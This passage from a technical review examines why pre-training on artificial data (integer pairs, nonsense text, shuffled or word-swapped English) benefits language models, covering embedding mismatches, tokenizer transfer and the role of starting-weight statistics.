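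Both percentages probably overstate the value of the artificial data, because the English model was weak. It learned from 118 million tokens and processed roughly a hundredth as much text as Sinha and colleagues' models. It scored 84.5 on QNLI, while their larger natural model scored 92.5. If English pre-training had raised the score to 92.5 here, the share for flat pairs on QNLI would fall from 71% to 53%. A larger network and longer training might also improve the artificial model, though its data presumably contains much less to learn. In preliminary runs with a 12-layer network, Chiang and Lee found the same pattern and slightly higher scores.

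They also conclude that data with longer dependencies is better for pre-training. The average gain was 7.2 points when the two copies of an integer were always adjacent, and 14.5 when they could be anywhere in the sequence. The gain from shuffled blocks rose from 4.7 points with blocks of 4 to 12.4 with blocks of 64. But STS-B accounts for most of this rise too. Without it, blocks of 6 add 5.6 points and blocks of 64 add 5.0, so the evidence that length matters for other tasks is weak.

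### Artificial habits in English sentences

The networks still apply patterns learned from the artificial data when they process English. Chiang and Lee hid one token of an English sentence and measured the uncertainty of the network's prediction for it, then hid the middle token as well and measured again. They repeated this for every position to find where hiding the middle token increased uncertainty most. For a network pre-trained on shuffled blocks of four tokens, this position was usually within three tokens of the middle, the maximum distance between two tokens in the same block.

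For nested pairs, the results alternated between high and low as the distance increased. This is because only complete pairs can stand between the two copies of an integer in the pre-training data, so the distance between the copies is always odd. A preference for odd distances is useless in English, so fine-tuning has to compensate for it. An average gain does not show this drawback of artificial pre-training.

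### Nested or crossing pairs

Flat pairs did slightly better than nested ones, or about equally well without STS-B, which suggests that hierarchy does not explain the success of nested integers in the 2020 study. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky had found the same thing with LSTMs, with perplexities of 170 and 171. Chiang and Lee conclude that the ability to model hierarchy may not be critical, placing less emphasis on hierarchy than their earlier paper did.

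Ri and Tsuruoka objected that pairs of identical tokens are a poor model of grammar, because related words in English usually differ, as "I" and "am" do. They gave each pair a distinct head and tail, so that a nested sequence looks like <52 <8 8> 52> and a flat one like <52 <8 52> 8>. They pre-trained small LSTMs and transformers on 12.8 million such sentences, froze them, learned new embeddings for English words, and measured perplexity on newspaper text.

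With distinct heads and tails, a transformer reached a perplexity of 160.6 after nested pre-training and 175.7 after flat pre-training. With identical tokens, it reached 212.4 after nested and 191.9 after flat, although LSTMs had a lower average perplexity after nested. The paper gives the same mean and standard deviation for the transformer trained on flat data as for the LSTM trained on nested heads and tails, so one of these figures may be an error. Nested data also worked better than flat data in a separate test with masked pre-training and dependency parsing.

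The nested and flat sentences also differed in how far apart the partners were. In the nested sentences, about 60% of heads came directly before their tails, because the program closed an open pair 60% of the time. In a flat sentence of 20 tokens, only about 10% of heads came directly before their tails. The advantage of nested sentences could therefore come from practice with nearby tokens, which matter a great deal in English. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023), in *Injecting structural hints*, matched the distances and used distinct opening and closing tokens. Training on crossing pairs prepared their GPT-2-sized networks better for learning English, Japanese and Basque than training on nested pairs did. So a network does not need hierarchical data to benefit from artificial pre-training, and whether hierarchy adds anything seems to depend on the design of the experiment.

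### Co-occurrence without words

Ri and Tsuruoka also built a language whose only structure is co-occurrence. Every token has a fixed random vector $v_w$, and every sentence gets a random topic vector $c$. They draw each token with probability proportional to $e^{c \cdot v_w}$, so tokens whose vectors point in similar directions tend to appear in the same sentences, in no particular order. None of these associations correspond to English ones, so a network can benefit only by learning the general skill of predicting a word from the rest of its sentence.

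That habit helped with left-to-right prediction, where networks pre-trained on this language predicted English better than networks with frozen random weights. This gives some support to Sinha and colleagues' emphasis on co-occurrence and suggests that part of the benefit does not depend on which words go together. But after masked pre-training, the same language gave no advantage over random weights in dependency parsing, whereas languages with distinct heads and tails did give one.

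To explain the differences, Ri and Tsuruoka trained linear probes to recover a token's neighbours from its output vector. Networks pre-trained on independent random tokens tended to retain less information about the neighbours than untrained ones. After masked pre-training, networks trained on the nested languages retained more about the nearest tokens than those trained on the flat ones. Ri and Tsuruoka suggest that the networks transfer the knowledge that tokens at particular nearby positions help to characterise a word, as "the" before a word suggests a noun. This explanation is incomplete, because in left-to-right prediction the networks trained on the most useful artificial language did not always retain the most information about neighbours.

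### A question as its own answer

Models can reach similar GLUE scores in very different ways. Chiang and Lee took models fine-tuned on QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a text answers a question, and gave them the same question as both inputs, for example "When did the bridge open?" The correct judgement is always that the second text does not answer the first.

| Pre-training data | Ordinary QNLI | Question paired with itself |
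|---|---|---|
| English | 84.5 | 64.8 |
| Nested pairs | 79.4 | 1.0 |
| Kannada | 76.8 | 8.6 |
| Shuffled blocks of 4 | 71.1 | 1.1 |
| None | 62.1 | 0.1 |
| Bigram | 59.8 | 53.8 |

The nested model comes within about 5 points of the English one on ordinary QNLI, but it almost always labels a copy of the question as answering that question. It evidently relies on words shared between the question and the candidate answer, which works well on the ordinary test. Pham and colleagues found that RoBERTa partly does the same.

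The network relies on the shortcut even more often without any pre-training than after artificial pre-training, so artificial pre-training does not create it. It can learn the shortcut from the QNLI examples themselves. English pre-training seems to counteract the shortcut, perhaps by teaching the network to recognise that a question is not a statement. Kannada pre-training provides little of this protection, so pre-training on a human language other than English is not enough.

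The test is narrow, because a model that rejected every pair would score 100%. The bigram model's 53.8% probably reflects near-random guessing, as its ordinary score was also close to chance. The English model still got more than a third of the repeated questions wrong. It had no advantage on reordered question pairs from PAWS, where all six models had F1 scores between 42.7 and 44.0 after fine-tuning on ordinary QQP.

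### Summaries of nonsense

In *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?*, Krishna, Bigham and Lipton (2021) studied the same question using T5-small, a transformer that reads one text and writes another. They generated documents by drawing at random from 5,000 meaningless three-letter words, such as "baa" and "caa". A program then wrote a "summary" of each document using simple operations, such as copying the first sentence, copying a sentence that contained a marked keyword, or reporting the largest number.

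After pre-training on 100,000 such examples, the network learned to summarise real texts. The table gives ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person. The last column divides the gain from nonsense pre-training by the public T5 model's gain, both measured against random initialisation.

| Texts to summarise | Random initialisation | Nonsense | Same operations on Wikipedia text | Public T5 | Share |
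|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (CNN and Daily Mail) | 9.9 | 35.2 | 34.1 | 39.4 | 86% |
| Basketball statistics | 4.0 | 39.1 | 38.6 | 37.5 | 105% |
| News, very short summaries | 15.5 | 20.4 | 22.3 | 29.2 | 36% |
| Film reviews | 10.2 | 15.7 | 19.2 | 24.7 | 38% |

Pre-training on nonsense thus provides an average of 95% of the gain on the two datasets with long summaries, but 37% on the two with short ones. The networks without pre-training score low partly because Krishna and colleagues fine-tuned on only 10,000 examples from each news dataset. More labelled data would presumably have narrowed the gap between them and the pre-trained networks.

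Copying explains much of the result for news. T5 scored 34.5 on news after pre-training on a task in which it had to reproduce a nonsense document and fill in a missing passage. When the task was to write only the missing passage, with nothing to copy, it scored 10.2, about the same as with random initialisation. Pre-training on the nonsense summaries barely changed the score of an older type of network with a built-in mechanism for copying words (29.7 without pre-training, 29.8 with it), apparently because that network could already do the copying that T5 had to learn.

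Krishna and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit of pre-training for summarisation may come from better starting weights rather than transferred knowledge. The nonsense text taught the network no English, but it did teach copying, which is a skill that transfers. Their better evidence for starting weights comes from a task in which the network had to continue a random document. The continuation was unrelated to the input, yet pre-training on this task raised the basketball score from 4.0 to 33.7.

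Learning to copy text is poor preparation for translation. In *Synthetic Pre-Training Tasks for Neural Machine Translation*, He, Blackwood and colleagues (2022) pre-trained networks on nonsense sentences and then fine-tuned them on real translations. Pre-training on copying lowered the BLEU score for Myanmar to English from 4.1 to 3.2. A harder task raised it to 11.4. In that task, the network replaced each nonsense word with its counterpart in a second vocabulary and sometimes swapped neighbouring groups of words, much as a translator reorders phrases.

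The gain depended on how much real data was available. The Myanmar-English data had 18,000 sentence pairs, and the Turkish-English data had 208,000. The same pre-training left the Turkish-to-English score almost unchanged, at 14.4 with it and 14.7 without.

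## Mismatched vocabularies and word embeddings

A network pre-trained on integers starts fine-tuning with arbitrary word embeddings, because the vector it learned for integer 870 now stands for an unrelated English token. Pre-training still helps such networks. But assigning arbitrary vectors to the tokens of a model pre-trained on English lowers its GLUE scores more than shuffling the words of every sentence does.

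### The link between words and vectors

The table shows an invented embedding matrix with two numbers for each of three tokens. Suppose the layers above the matrix have learned to treat the first number as a measure of praise.

| Token | Trained vector | After swapping rows | After reinitialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.02, −0.01) |
| dull | (−3, 0) | (3, 0) | (−0.01, 0.03) |
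| film | (0, 1) | (−3, 0) | (0.01, 0.02) |

With the trained vectors, the first numbers add up to 3 for "good film" and −3 for "dull film". After the swap the totals are −3 and 0, so the layers treat "good film" as criticism. The swap keeps the same three vectors and changes only which word each one represents. Reinitialisation also destroys the vectors themselves, so the layers receive numbers unlike any they learned to process.

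Shuffling a sentence permutes its tokens, while swapping rows permutes the embeddings assigned to the vocabulary. Let $S$ be a matrix with one row for each position in a sentence and a 1 in the column of the token at that position. The network's input vectors are $SE$, where $E$ is the embedding matrix. Shuffling the sentence gives $PSE$ and swapping the rows of $E$ gives $SQE$, where $P$ and $Q$ are permutation matrices. $P$ changes from sentence to sentence, but $Q$ is the same for the whole language.

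Because $Q$ is fixed, swapping rows loses no information. It only renames the tokens, which did little harm when Sperduti and Moreo sorted the letters of each word in both pre-training and fine-tuning. Renaming hurts when the names change between the two stages. The network then has to correct its embedding matrix row by row, and it learns little during fine-tuning about tokens that are rare in the labelled examples.

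### GLUE in altered Englishes

In *Oolong*, Wu, Papadimitriou and Tamkin (2022) rewrote GLUE in several altered versions of English, changing training and test examples in the same way, and fine-tuned the public RoBERTa on each version. In one version, they consistently replaced each token with another, so "until the tragedy beneath it all" became "illy sometimes distinction brook gruesome discredited". In another, they swapped whole words before splitting them into tokens. If "cat" becomes "audible" and "bravery" becomes "visible", the piece "ible" no longer has a consistent role.

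The word-order tests used random order, reversed order, and the order French or Japanese would give the parts of noun and verb phrases. The table gives the drop in the GLUE average reported in the first version of the paper. The last column counts reinitialised embeddings as 0%, so the share for random order is (40 − 13) / 40 = 68%.

| Change | Drop in GLUE average | Share of gain retained |
|---|---|---|
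| Reinitialised embeddings | 40% | 0% |
| Swapped tokens | 21% | 48% |
| Swapped whole words | 19% | 53% |
| Random word order | 13% | 68% |
| Reversed word order | 10% | 75% |
| French or Japanese order | 7–9% | 78–83% |

These shares are rough because the floor may be too low. In Alajrami and Aletras's experiments, the base model pre-trained on random labels performed much like an untrained network, yet it scored only 29% below the MLM model. A higher floor would lower all the shares but keep their ranking the same. CoLA probably also accounts for much of the drop for random order.

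Giving the network trained vectors, even ones that belong to the wrong words, removes about half of the damage from reinitialisation. Wu and colleagues conclude that trained layers need vectors from a plausible "language space", and that the other half of the damage comes from losing information about specific tokens.

They then gave the model further MLM training on about 15 million tokens of each altered English before fine-tuning. This reduced the drop for reinitialised embeddings from 40% to 18%, but the drop for swapped tokens only from 21% to 18%. The drops for French and Japanese word order shrank to a few points. The first version's abstract gives drops of 3% to 6% for changes in word order and 18% for embeddings, which seem to be the figures after this further training.

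Fifteen million tokens are less than 0.5% of BERT's pre-training text. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each vocabulary entry appears 300 times on average, and rare ones appear far less often. A new word order, by contrast, follows a few rules that apply in nearly every sentence, so the model can learn it from much less text.

Changing the tokenizer made little difference. The effect was less than 2%, according to the abstract of the paper's first version, even though a Dutch tokenizer split "mounting tension" into "mo unt ing te n sion" and a French one made the inputs 22% longer. However, every new tokenizer came with reinitialised embeddings, so this figure is the additional effect on a model that had already lost its learned embeddings. A poor tokenizer might do more harm to a model with good embeddings.

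The final version, by Wu, Tamkin and Papadimitriou (2023), extends the tests to DeBERTa and to XLM-R, a model pre-trained on many languages. Both models also largely adapted to new word orders but had difficulty recovering from changes to their embeddings.

### Which tasks survive a swap

Wu, Liu and Potts (2021), in *Identifying the Limits of Cross-Domain Knowledge Transfer for Pretrained Models*, had already tested BERT on English with swapped words. They replaced each word throughout a dataset with another word of similar frequency that BERT splits into the same number of tokens. For comparison, they trained an LSTM with pretrained word vectors on ordinary English. The table gives accuracy for most tasks and F1 for SST-3 and name recognition, all multiplied by 100.

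| Task | BERT, normal words | BERT, swapped words | LSTM, normal words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, three classes (SST-3) | 71 | 65 | 62 |
| Inference (SNLI) | 91 | 84 | 78 |
| QNLI | 91 | 82 | 68 |
| MRPC | 86 | 82 | 72 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 97 | 86 | 85 |
| Recognising names | 95 | 74 | 75 |

On the four classification tasks, BERT given substituted words still scores higher than the LSTM given the original words. On QNLI, it retains about 69% of the gain from pre-training, if that gain is measured from the score of Sinha and colleagues' randomly initialised RoBERTa. Replacing words without regard to frequency lowers classification scores by another 1 to 4 points.

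A bag-of-words classifier trained on normal text did much worse on the swapped text, so the swaps did not happen to preserve meaning, for instance by exchanging "good" with "great". Randomly initialised BERT models adapted to swapped words much less well than pre-trained ones, so some of what BERT's layers learn in pre-training is useful without the correct vocabulary.

The losses are larger when the model has to label each word. A classifier for sentence pairs can match repeated words whichever tokens represent them, but recognising a name often depends on information about that particular word. GLUE has no word-labelling tasks, so it probably understates the importance of word identity.

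### Fifty vectors for 30,000 tokens

Chiang and Lee restricted the vocabulary during pre-training instead. They generated nested pairs of integers as before, but with only 50, 500 or 5,000 different integers. The embedding matrix kept its full size of about 30,000 rows, so most rows stood for tokens that never occurred.

| Pre-training | GLUE average | STS-B | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
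| 50 integers | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| 500 integers | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| 5,000 integers | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Full vocabulary | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 50 integers, vectors then copied to all rows | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

Pre-training with a vocabulary of 50 integers brought no benefit on average. Chiang and Lee attribute this to the unused rows of the embedding matrix. Tokens that occur in pre-training receive much larger updates than those that do not, so most English tokens enter fine-tuning with vectors that the layers never learned to process.

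To test this, they copied the 50 trained vectors into the unused rows before fine-tuning. Each vector was shared by about 600 English tokens, so many unrelated words started with identical embeddings, though fine-tuning could separate them. Copying restored about 70% of the gain from the full vocabulary, or 53% excluding STS-B. These percentages are approximate, but the rise on STS-B from 0.18 to 0.65 is larger than the usual noise.

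In their follow-up study, Chiang and Lee did the reverse. They kept the layers from artificial pre-training, gave every token a new random vector and fine-tuned the whole network. This network did as badly as one trained from scratch. The layers therefore contain something useful, but fine-tuning cannot use it when the vectors are unsuitable.

### Why arbitrary vectors can work

The same study found that assigning the integers' vectors to English tokens at random worked as well as matching integers and words by frequency. Yet the same kind of arbitrary assignment lowered RoBERTa's GLUE average by 21% in the *Oolong* experiments.

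The difference comes from what the two networks had to learn about individual tokens. In data made of pairs, the only thing that matters about 870 is whether another 870 occurs nearby. If the program draws all integers equally often, swapping 870 and 4 throughout the corpus produces an equally likely one. The layers can learn to find matching vectors, but they have nothing to learn about 870 in particular. Once fine-tuning begins, they can match two occurrences of "bridge" just as well with 870's vector as with any other.

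English tokens are not interchangeable in this way. A network that predicts hidden words has to learn that "dull" and "thrilling" fit different reviews, and its layers come to rely on particular differences between the two words' vectors. After the embedding rows are swapped, the network can still match words, but it applies everything it learned about "dull" to some other token.

Shuffled blocks of consecutive integers complicate this explanation, because 1206 does have a special relation to 1207. But these relations don't correspond to relations between English words, so every assignment of integers to words is about equally wrong. The network trained on English is unusual because it has a correct assignment, which can be lost.

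BERT also starts from a much higher score. With swapped words, it scored 82 on QNLI, and 79 when the replacements ignored word frequency. Chiang and Lee's network trained on nested integers scored 77 with its arbitrary vectors. Their network had far less pre-training than BERT, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that an English model badly hurt by a swap can still do at least as well as a model trained on artificial data.

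Chiang and Lee also tried adding English word embeddings to the networks pre-trained on artificial data. They trained only the embeddings and the output layer on English Wikipedia, then fine-tuned the whole network on GLUE. The average GLUE score for the network pre-trained on nested integers rose only from 0.66 to 0.67, compared with 0.72 for English pre-training. The Java network improved the most, from 0.56 to 0.60. English embeddings did not make up for layers that had not been pre-trained on English, at least with this amount of embedding training.

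### New embeddings under frozen layers

With enough text, a network can learn a complete new set of embeddings while its layers stay fixed. Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, used this to move an English BERT to other languages in four steps:

1. Pre-train the whole network on English.
2. Freeze the layers and learn new token embeddings from scratch, using text in, say, Spanish and the same pre-training tasks.
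3. Put the English embeddings back, freeze them, and fine-tune the layers on English labelled examples.
4. Replace the English embeddings with the Spanish ones and test the network on Spanish.

The network never receives a labelled Spanish example, and the two vocabularies are separate. On XNLI, which translates inference problems like those in MNLI into 14 languages, this basic method averaged 67.8% accuracy. Learning new position embeddings as well raised the score to 69.1%, and adding noise during fine-tuning raised it to 70.0%. Networks pre-trained on English and the other language together averaged 71.1%.

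Layers trained only on English can therefore process other languages when given suitable embeddings. This is consistent with the poor recovery in *Oolong*, because Artetxe and colleagues trained the new embeddings for 250,000 steps on Wikipedia.

Grammatical knowledge transferred less well. *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations* probed models pre-trained on various languages, with new English embeddings under their frozen layers. On Marvin and Linzen's English sentences, these models chose the right verb form 62.7% of the time on average, against 86.5% for an ordinary English model. They scored 58.7% at judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, and the ordinary model scored 59.1%.

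Differences between the languages do not explain the drop in verb agreement, because a model whose layers came from English scored only 58.2% with relearned English embeddings. Even when the grammar is the same, new embeddings apparently do not give the frozen layers all the information they need to apply what they learned.

The method also seems to require a monolingual original model. *Embedding structure matters* (2023) tried it on XLM-R, and the result was much worse than the unmodified model in every experiment. The paper suggests that different languages or scripts occupy different regions of XLM-R's embedding space, and that new random embeddings don't end up in the right region.

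### New words in a new order

Deshpande, Talukdar and Narasimhan (2021), in *When is BERT Multilingual?*, changed words and word order separately and together. They pre-trained each network on a natural language and an altered copy of it, fine-tuned it on labelled examples in the natural language, and tested it on the altered one. The table shows how many points lower this score was than the score after fine-tuning on the altered language itself, averaged over English, French, Hindi and Arabic.

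| Altered language | XNLI | Recognising names | Part-of-speech tagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| New symbol for every token, same order | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Same tokens, grammar of another language | 0.9 | 14.6 | 4.4 |
| Same tokens, random order | 3.6 | 26.3 | 11.2 |
| Same tokens, reversed order | 10.2 | 49.1 | 30.2 |

A complete change of vocabulary barely reduces performance here, and changes in word order reduce it more, the opposite of the *Oolong* result. The main reason is that pre-training included about 100 million tokens of the altered language. That was enough for the networks to learn that a new symbol plays the same role as its English counterpart, since both occur in the same contexts and the same order.

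When both words and order change, the network loses this evidence. For English, the gap on XNLI was about 2 points with new symbols, 3 with reversed order and 19 with both. Combining random order with new symbols was over 40 points worse on part-of-speech tagging than random order alone.

Deshpande and colleagues checked whether each token's nearest neighbour in the other language's embeddings was its true counterpart. The share of correct matches had a rank correlation of 0.94 with transfer on XNLI. This correlation comes from only about six settings and does not show that better alignment causes better transfer, but it fits the other results. Word order seems to help the network learn which words correspond, even for a task that needs little word order after that.

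### Replacing vocabularies in current models

Developers now replace or extend vocabularies so that left-to-right models process other languages more efficiently. In *TokAlign*, Li, Zhang and Zong (2025) split the same text with the old and new tokenizers, learned a vector for each token from how often it appears near others, and gave each new token the embedding of the most similar old one. Tokens in both vocabularies kept their embeddings.

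Replacing the vocabulary of Pythia, a model with 1 billion weights, raised its perplexity on English from 21.7 to about 100. Further training brought it down to 23.6. A rival method that uses a separate network to generate the embeddings started at about 130 and ended at 26.4. Co-occurrence alone can identify a useful substitute for many tokens, but the match is too crude to use without more training.

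Another approach freezes the model's layers and trains new embeddings to fit them. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) trains the embeddings to reproduce the original model's behaviour in its attention layers. Models adapted with *Token Distillation* (2025), which also uses frozen layers, generally performed somewhat worse than with their original tokenization, but came close after moderate further training.

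These methods disrupt the model less than the swap in *Oolong* because many tokens keep their old vectors, but training new embeddings alone may not fully restore performance. In *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), changing the vocabulary lowered an average benchmark score by 5.8 points. Training only the new embedding rows on 600 billion tokens recovered 4.8 points, and closing the remaining gap required training the whole model. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) likewise cites earlier evidence that replacing a tokenizer takes extensive further pre-training.

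### Word identity compared with word order

For a model already trained on English, mismatching words and embeddings hurts GLUE performance more than shuffling word order does, and the damage is harder to repair. This helps explain why pre-training on shuffled text lowers performance so little. Each word keeps its own vector, so what the network learns about "dull" from scrambled reviews is available when "dull" appears in a fine-tuning example.

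The comparison is fair only for GLUE, where most tasks need little word order. It is also between a change that affects tens of thousands of separate embedding rows and one that the network can handle with a few general adjustments. The ranking can reverse when there is enough text in the new vocabulary, as in Deshpande and colleagues' experiments.

The swap experiments show that much of the benefit of pre-training is tied to individual words, but they don't prove that pre-training teaches only co-occurrence. Swapping embedding rows disconnects everything a network has learned about particular words, including which verbs take an object and which nouns are plural, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of a word's grammar from the effect of which words it appears with.

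## Better starting weights as an explanation

Pre-training on integers or nonsense words helps a network even though it learns nothing about the words of the later task. One possible reason is that pre-training leaves the weights easier to train, whatever the data. A network with random weights may learn badly for reasons unrelated to language, such as numbers that are too large in some layers. In that case, better starting weights could provide part of the benefit without any pre-training. *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks* (Wu, Li and Liang, 2022) tested this by using simpler and simpler pre-training tasks, and finally discarding the trained weights.

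### Substituting, deleting and copying symbols

They fine-tuned T5-small, the 60-million-weight network from the nonsense-summary experiments, on six tasks: summarising news, turning requests into formal queries (MTOP and WebQSP), answering SQuAD questions, translating Java code into C#, and predicting which chemicals react to form a given product.

The pre-training data contained a million examples of each artificial task, built from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The most complex task, LIME, involves substituting symbols. An example consists of a rule such as A \* A + B = C, a list of substitutions (a for A, b for B, d + e for C), and the result, a \* a + b = d + e. The network receives two of these and generates the third. Each example uses new random symbols, so the network cannot memorise what they stand for. In Set, the network deletes repeated tokens, so "a a c b a b" becomes "a c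 b". In Identity, it copies the input unchanged.

The table gives ROUGE-1 for the news summaries and the percentage of exactly correct answers for the other tasks. The last column averages the six shares of gain retained. Each share is calculated with random initialisation as the floor and the public T5-small as the natural model.

| Starting weights | News | MTOP | WebQSP | SQuAD | Java to C# | Chemistry | Mean share |
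|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public T5 | 35.8 | 81.0 | 83.1 | 77.5 | 61.6 | 43.1 | 100% |
| Wikipedia, 10,000 steps | 34.0 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 67.1 | 60.2 | 41.1 | 77% |
| LIME | 33.2 | 73.7 | 75.2 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 41.1 | 67% |
| Set | 32.8 | 71.7 | 72.2 | 48.3 | 59.4 | 40.9 | 65% |
| Identity | 30.2 | 68.6 | 69.8 | 26.1 | 57.8 | 40.5 | 46% |
| Means and standard deviations from Set | 29.4 | 67.3 | 63.0 | 31.1 | 58.4 | 38.7 | 39% |
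| Random, with one scale lowered to 0.2 | 28.2 | 56.4 | 30.6 | 28.2 | 57.0 | 39.4 | 21% |
| Random | 18.9 | 38.6 | 28.2 | 17.2 | 57.0 | 39.2 | 0% |

The Set task does almost as well as LIME. Even the Identity task roughly matches two more elaborate tasks from earlier studies, nested brackets (49%) and nonsense summaries (47%). An artificial task can therefore be useful without resembling language, logic or summarising.

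The averages hide large differences between tasks. On SQuAD, Identity retains 15% of the gain, or (26.1 − 17.2) / (77.5 − 17.2), but on WebQSP it retains 76%. Practice in copying seems to help with queries as well as summaries, but helps little with finding answers. Set retains 52% on SQuAD, perhaps because deleting repeats teaches a network to compare tokens, which also helps it match questions to passages.

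Natural pre-training adds only 4.6 points on the code task and 3.9 on the chemistry task. One point of noise on either task changes its share by about 25 percentage points, and these two tasks make up a third of the average. The benefit also shrinks as labelled data grows, from 16.9 points on the news task with 10,000 training articles to 4.0 with 100,000.

The strongest evidence against a purely generic benefit comes from a model that Wu and colleagues pre-trained on Wikipedia for 10,000 steps, about 2% as many as the public T5. It retains 77% of the gain, more than any model pre-trained on an artificial task, including Set, which had the same number of steps, and LIME, which had three times as many. Its lead over LIME is largest on SQuAD, at 16.7 points. It also does at least as well as all the artificial-task models on code and chemistry, so real text seems to teach something useful beyond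 English.

### Keeping only means and standard deviations

To find out how much of the benefit comes from the general size of the weights, Wu and colleagues took four steps:

1. Pre-train the network on an artificial task such as Set.
2. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in each weight matrix.
3. Discard the matrix and fill a new one with random numbers from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation.
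4. Fine-tune the new network on the real task.

They illustrate the second step with the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ 2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its mean is (−1 + 2 + 2 + 5) / 4 = 2. The entries differ from the mean by −3, 0, 0 and 3, and the squares of these differences add up to 18. Dividing by 3, one less than the number of entries, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 2.4. A new matrix drawn from this distribution might be

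$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The old matrix turns the vector (1, 1) into (1, 7), and the new one turns it into (2, 5). The new matrix has numbers of a similar size but has lost whatever computation the old one had learned. T5-small has about 130 matrices and scale vectors, so roughly 260 numbers replace 60 million trained weights.

With the statistics from Set, this method retains 39% of the natural gain, or three fifths of what the intact Set weights retain. The paper's discussion says that statistics can recover more than 70% of the benefit of artificial pre-training, but that figure comes from the news and MTOP tasks. The Set statistics recover 45% of the benefit on SQuAD, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points between runs, and none on chemistry.

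Wu and colleagues then looked for the statistics that mattered most. Before each attention layer, T5 rescales every token's vector to a standard size and multiplies it by a learned scale, which normally starts at 1. After artificial pre-training, the average scale was below 0.4 in most layers. Copying only these scales into a random network helped considerably, while copying only the standard deviations of the attention matrices did not.

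Finally, they skipped pre-training and lowered the starting scale in an otherwise ordinary random network. Scales of 0.2 and 0.4 each give 21% of the natural gain on average, nearly all of it from news, MTOP and SQuAD. The value matters, because a scale of 0.05 lowers the MTOP score to 25.7, compared with 38.6 for the ordinary random network.

A lower scale might help because of how attention is calculated. The score for a pair of tokens multiplies one token's vector by the other's, so a scale of 0.2 multiplies scores within a text by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If a token has scores of 5 and 0 for two other tokens, it takes 99% of its information from the first and 1% from the second. With the lower scale, the scores become 0.2 and 0, and the proportions become 55% and 45%. When attention starts out nearly all-or-nothing, small changes to the scores hardly affect the proportions, so training has difficulty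 correcting attention to the wrong token. The paper does not test this mechanism.

### What carries over to BERT

The percentages do not apply directly to BERT, because T5 has to learn to generate its answers, while BERT only has to choose a label. BERT also normalises its vectors after each attention layer rather than before, so it has no exact counterpart to the scale that Wu and colleagues lowered.

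Experiments on BERT-type models offer less support for a generic benefit. Chiang and Lee's network gained nothing on GLUE from pre-training on uniformly random integers, and Sinha and colleagues' model got only 13% of the gain from natural English when pre-trained on randomly drawn English words. Pre-training on arbitrary data is therefore not enough to produce good starting weights. These results leave open whether starting with the weight statistics of a network pre-trained on English would help. Researchers could test this directly by redrawing the weights of a pre-trained RoBERTa from their means and standard deviations, then fine-tuning the result on GLUE.

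The T5 results show that a gain over random initialisation can include a correction for badly chosen starting weights. The score without pre-training also depends on the training set-up. T5-small without pre-training scored 18.9 on the 10,000 news articles in this study, but 9.9 in the earlier study of nonsense summaries, which used a different optimiser.

### Pre-training on the task's own text

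Another way to separate better starting weights from knowledge is to remove the large corpus. *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora* (Krishna, Garg and colleagues, 2022) pre-trained networks only on the unlabeled text of a task's training examples, then fine-tuned them on the same examples with labels. The ten classification datasets ranged from 27 megabytes to 1.4 gigabytes of text, compared with about 13 gigabytes for the usual corpus of books and Wikipedia.

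The main model was ELECTRA-small, a network with 14 million weights that learns to detect replaced words. The table shows six of the ten datasets, and its last column gives each model's GLUE average after pre-training on that dataset's text. A randomly initialised model scores 53.2 and the public ELECTRA-small scores 79.4.

| Dataset | Text (MB) | Random | Own text | Same amount of Wikipedia | Public ELECTRA | Share, own text | GLUE, own text |
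|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews (news topics) | 27 | 91.8 | 94.3 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 131% | 74.3 |
| QQP | 43 | 82.9 | 90.7 | 89.2 | 90.3 | 104% | 75.4 |
| MNLI | 65 | 65.5 | 78.4 | 78.6 | 82.3 | 77% | 78.3 |
| PAWS (larger, automatically labelled version) | 139 | 50.0 | 97.5 | 97.4 | 97.3 | 100% | 74.7 |
| Discovery (linking words) | 293 | 17.0 | 22.4 | 22.5 | 24.6 | 71% | 77.3 |
| Yahoo (topics of answers) | 461 | 61.9 | 65.3 | 64.4 | 64.6 | 127% | 79.5 |

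Over all ten datasets, pre-training on the task's own text provides 103.7% of the public model's gain on average. This average overstates the benefit, because some of the highest shares come from tasks where pre-training hardly matters. On AGNews, the share is 131%, but this is a gain of 2.6 points compared with the public model's 2.0. On MNLI, where the public model gains 16.8 points, the share is 77%.

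The larger RoBERTa-base retained over 85% of the gain on nine of the ten datasets, but some of its scores without pre-training are suspiciously low. On MNLI, the randomly initialised network scored 31.8, slightly worse than guessing, while Sinha and colleagues' randomly initialised RoBERTa scored 65.7. Using 65.7 as the baseline reduces the share of the gain retained by pre-training on the task's own text from 88% to 62%.

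Pre-training on the task's own text provides less of the gain when the output is more complex than a single label. On SQuAD, ELECTRA and RoBERTa both retain 78% of the gain. On recognising names, ELECTRA retains 75% and RoBERTa 40%. RoBERTa also retains only 41% on SWAG, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a described situation.

These results show that a network can get much of the benefit on classification tasks without knowledge from a huge corpus. The benefit may still depend on knowledge of English, because the task texts can teach grammar and word meanings. Pre-training makes far more use of these texts than fine-tuning does. ELECTRA processed up to 16 billion tokens, so it must have gone through the small AGNews collection more than a thousand times, with changing words to detect.

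The content of the text also matters. The MNLI model scores 78.3 on GLUE when related sentences in the pre-training text stay next to each other, but only 62.8 when they are in random order. If the benefit came only from well-sized weights, it should not depend so heavily on sentence order.

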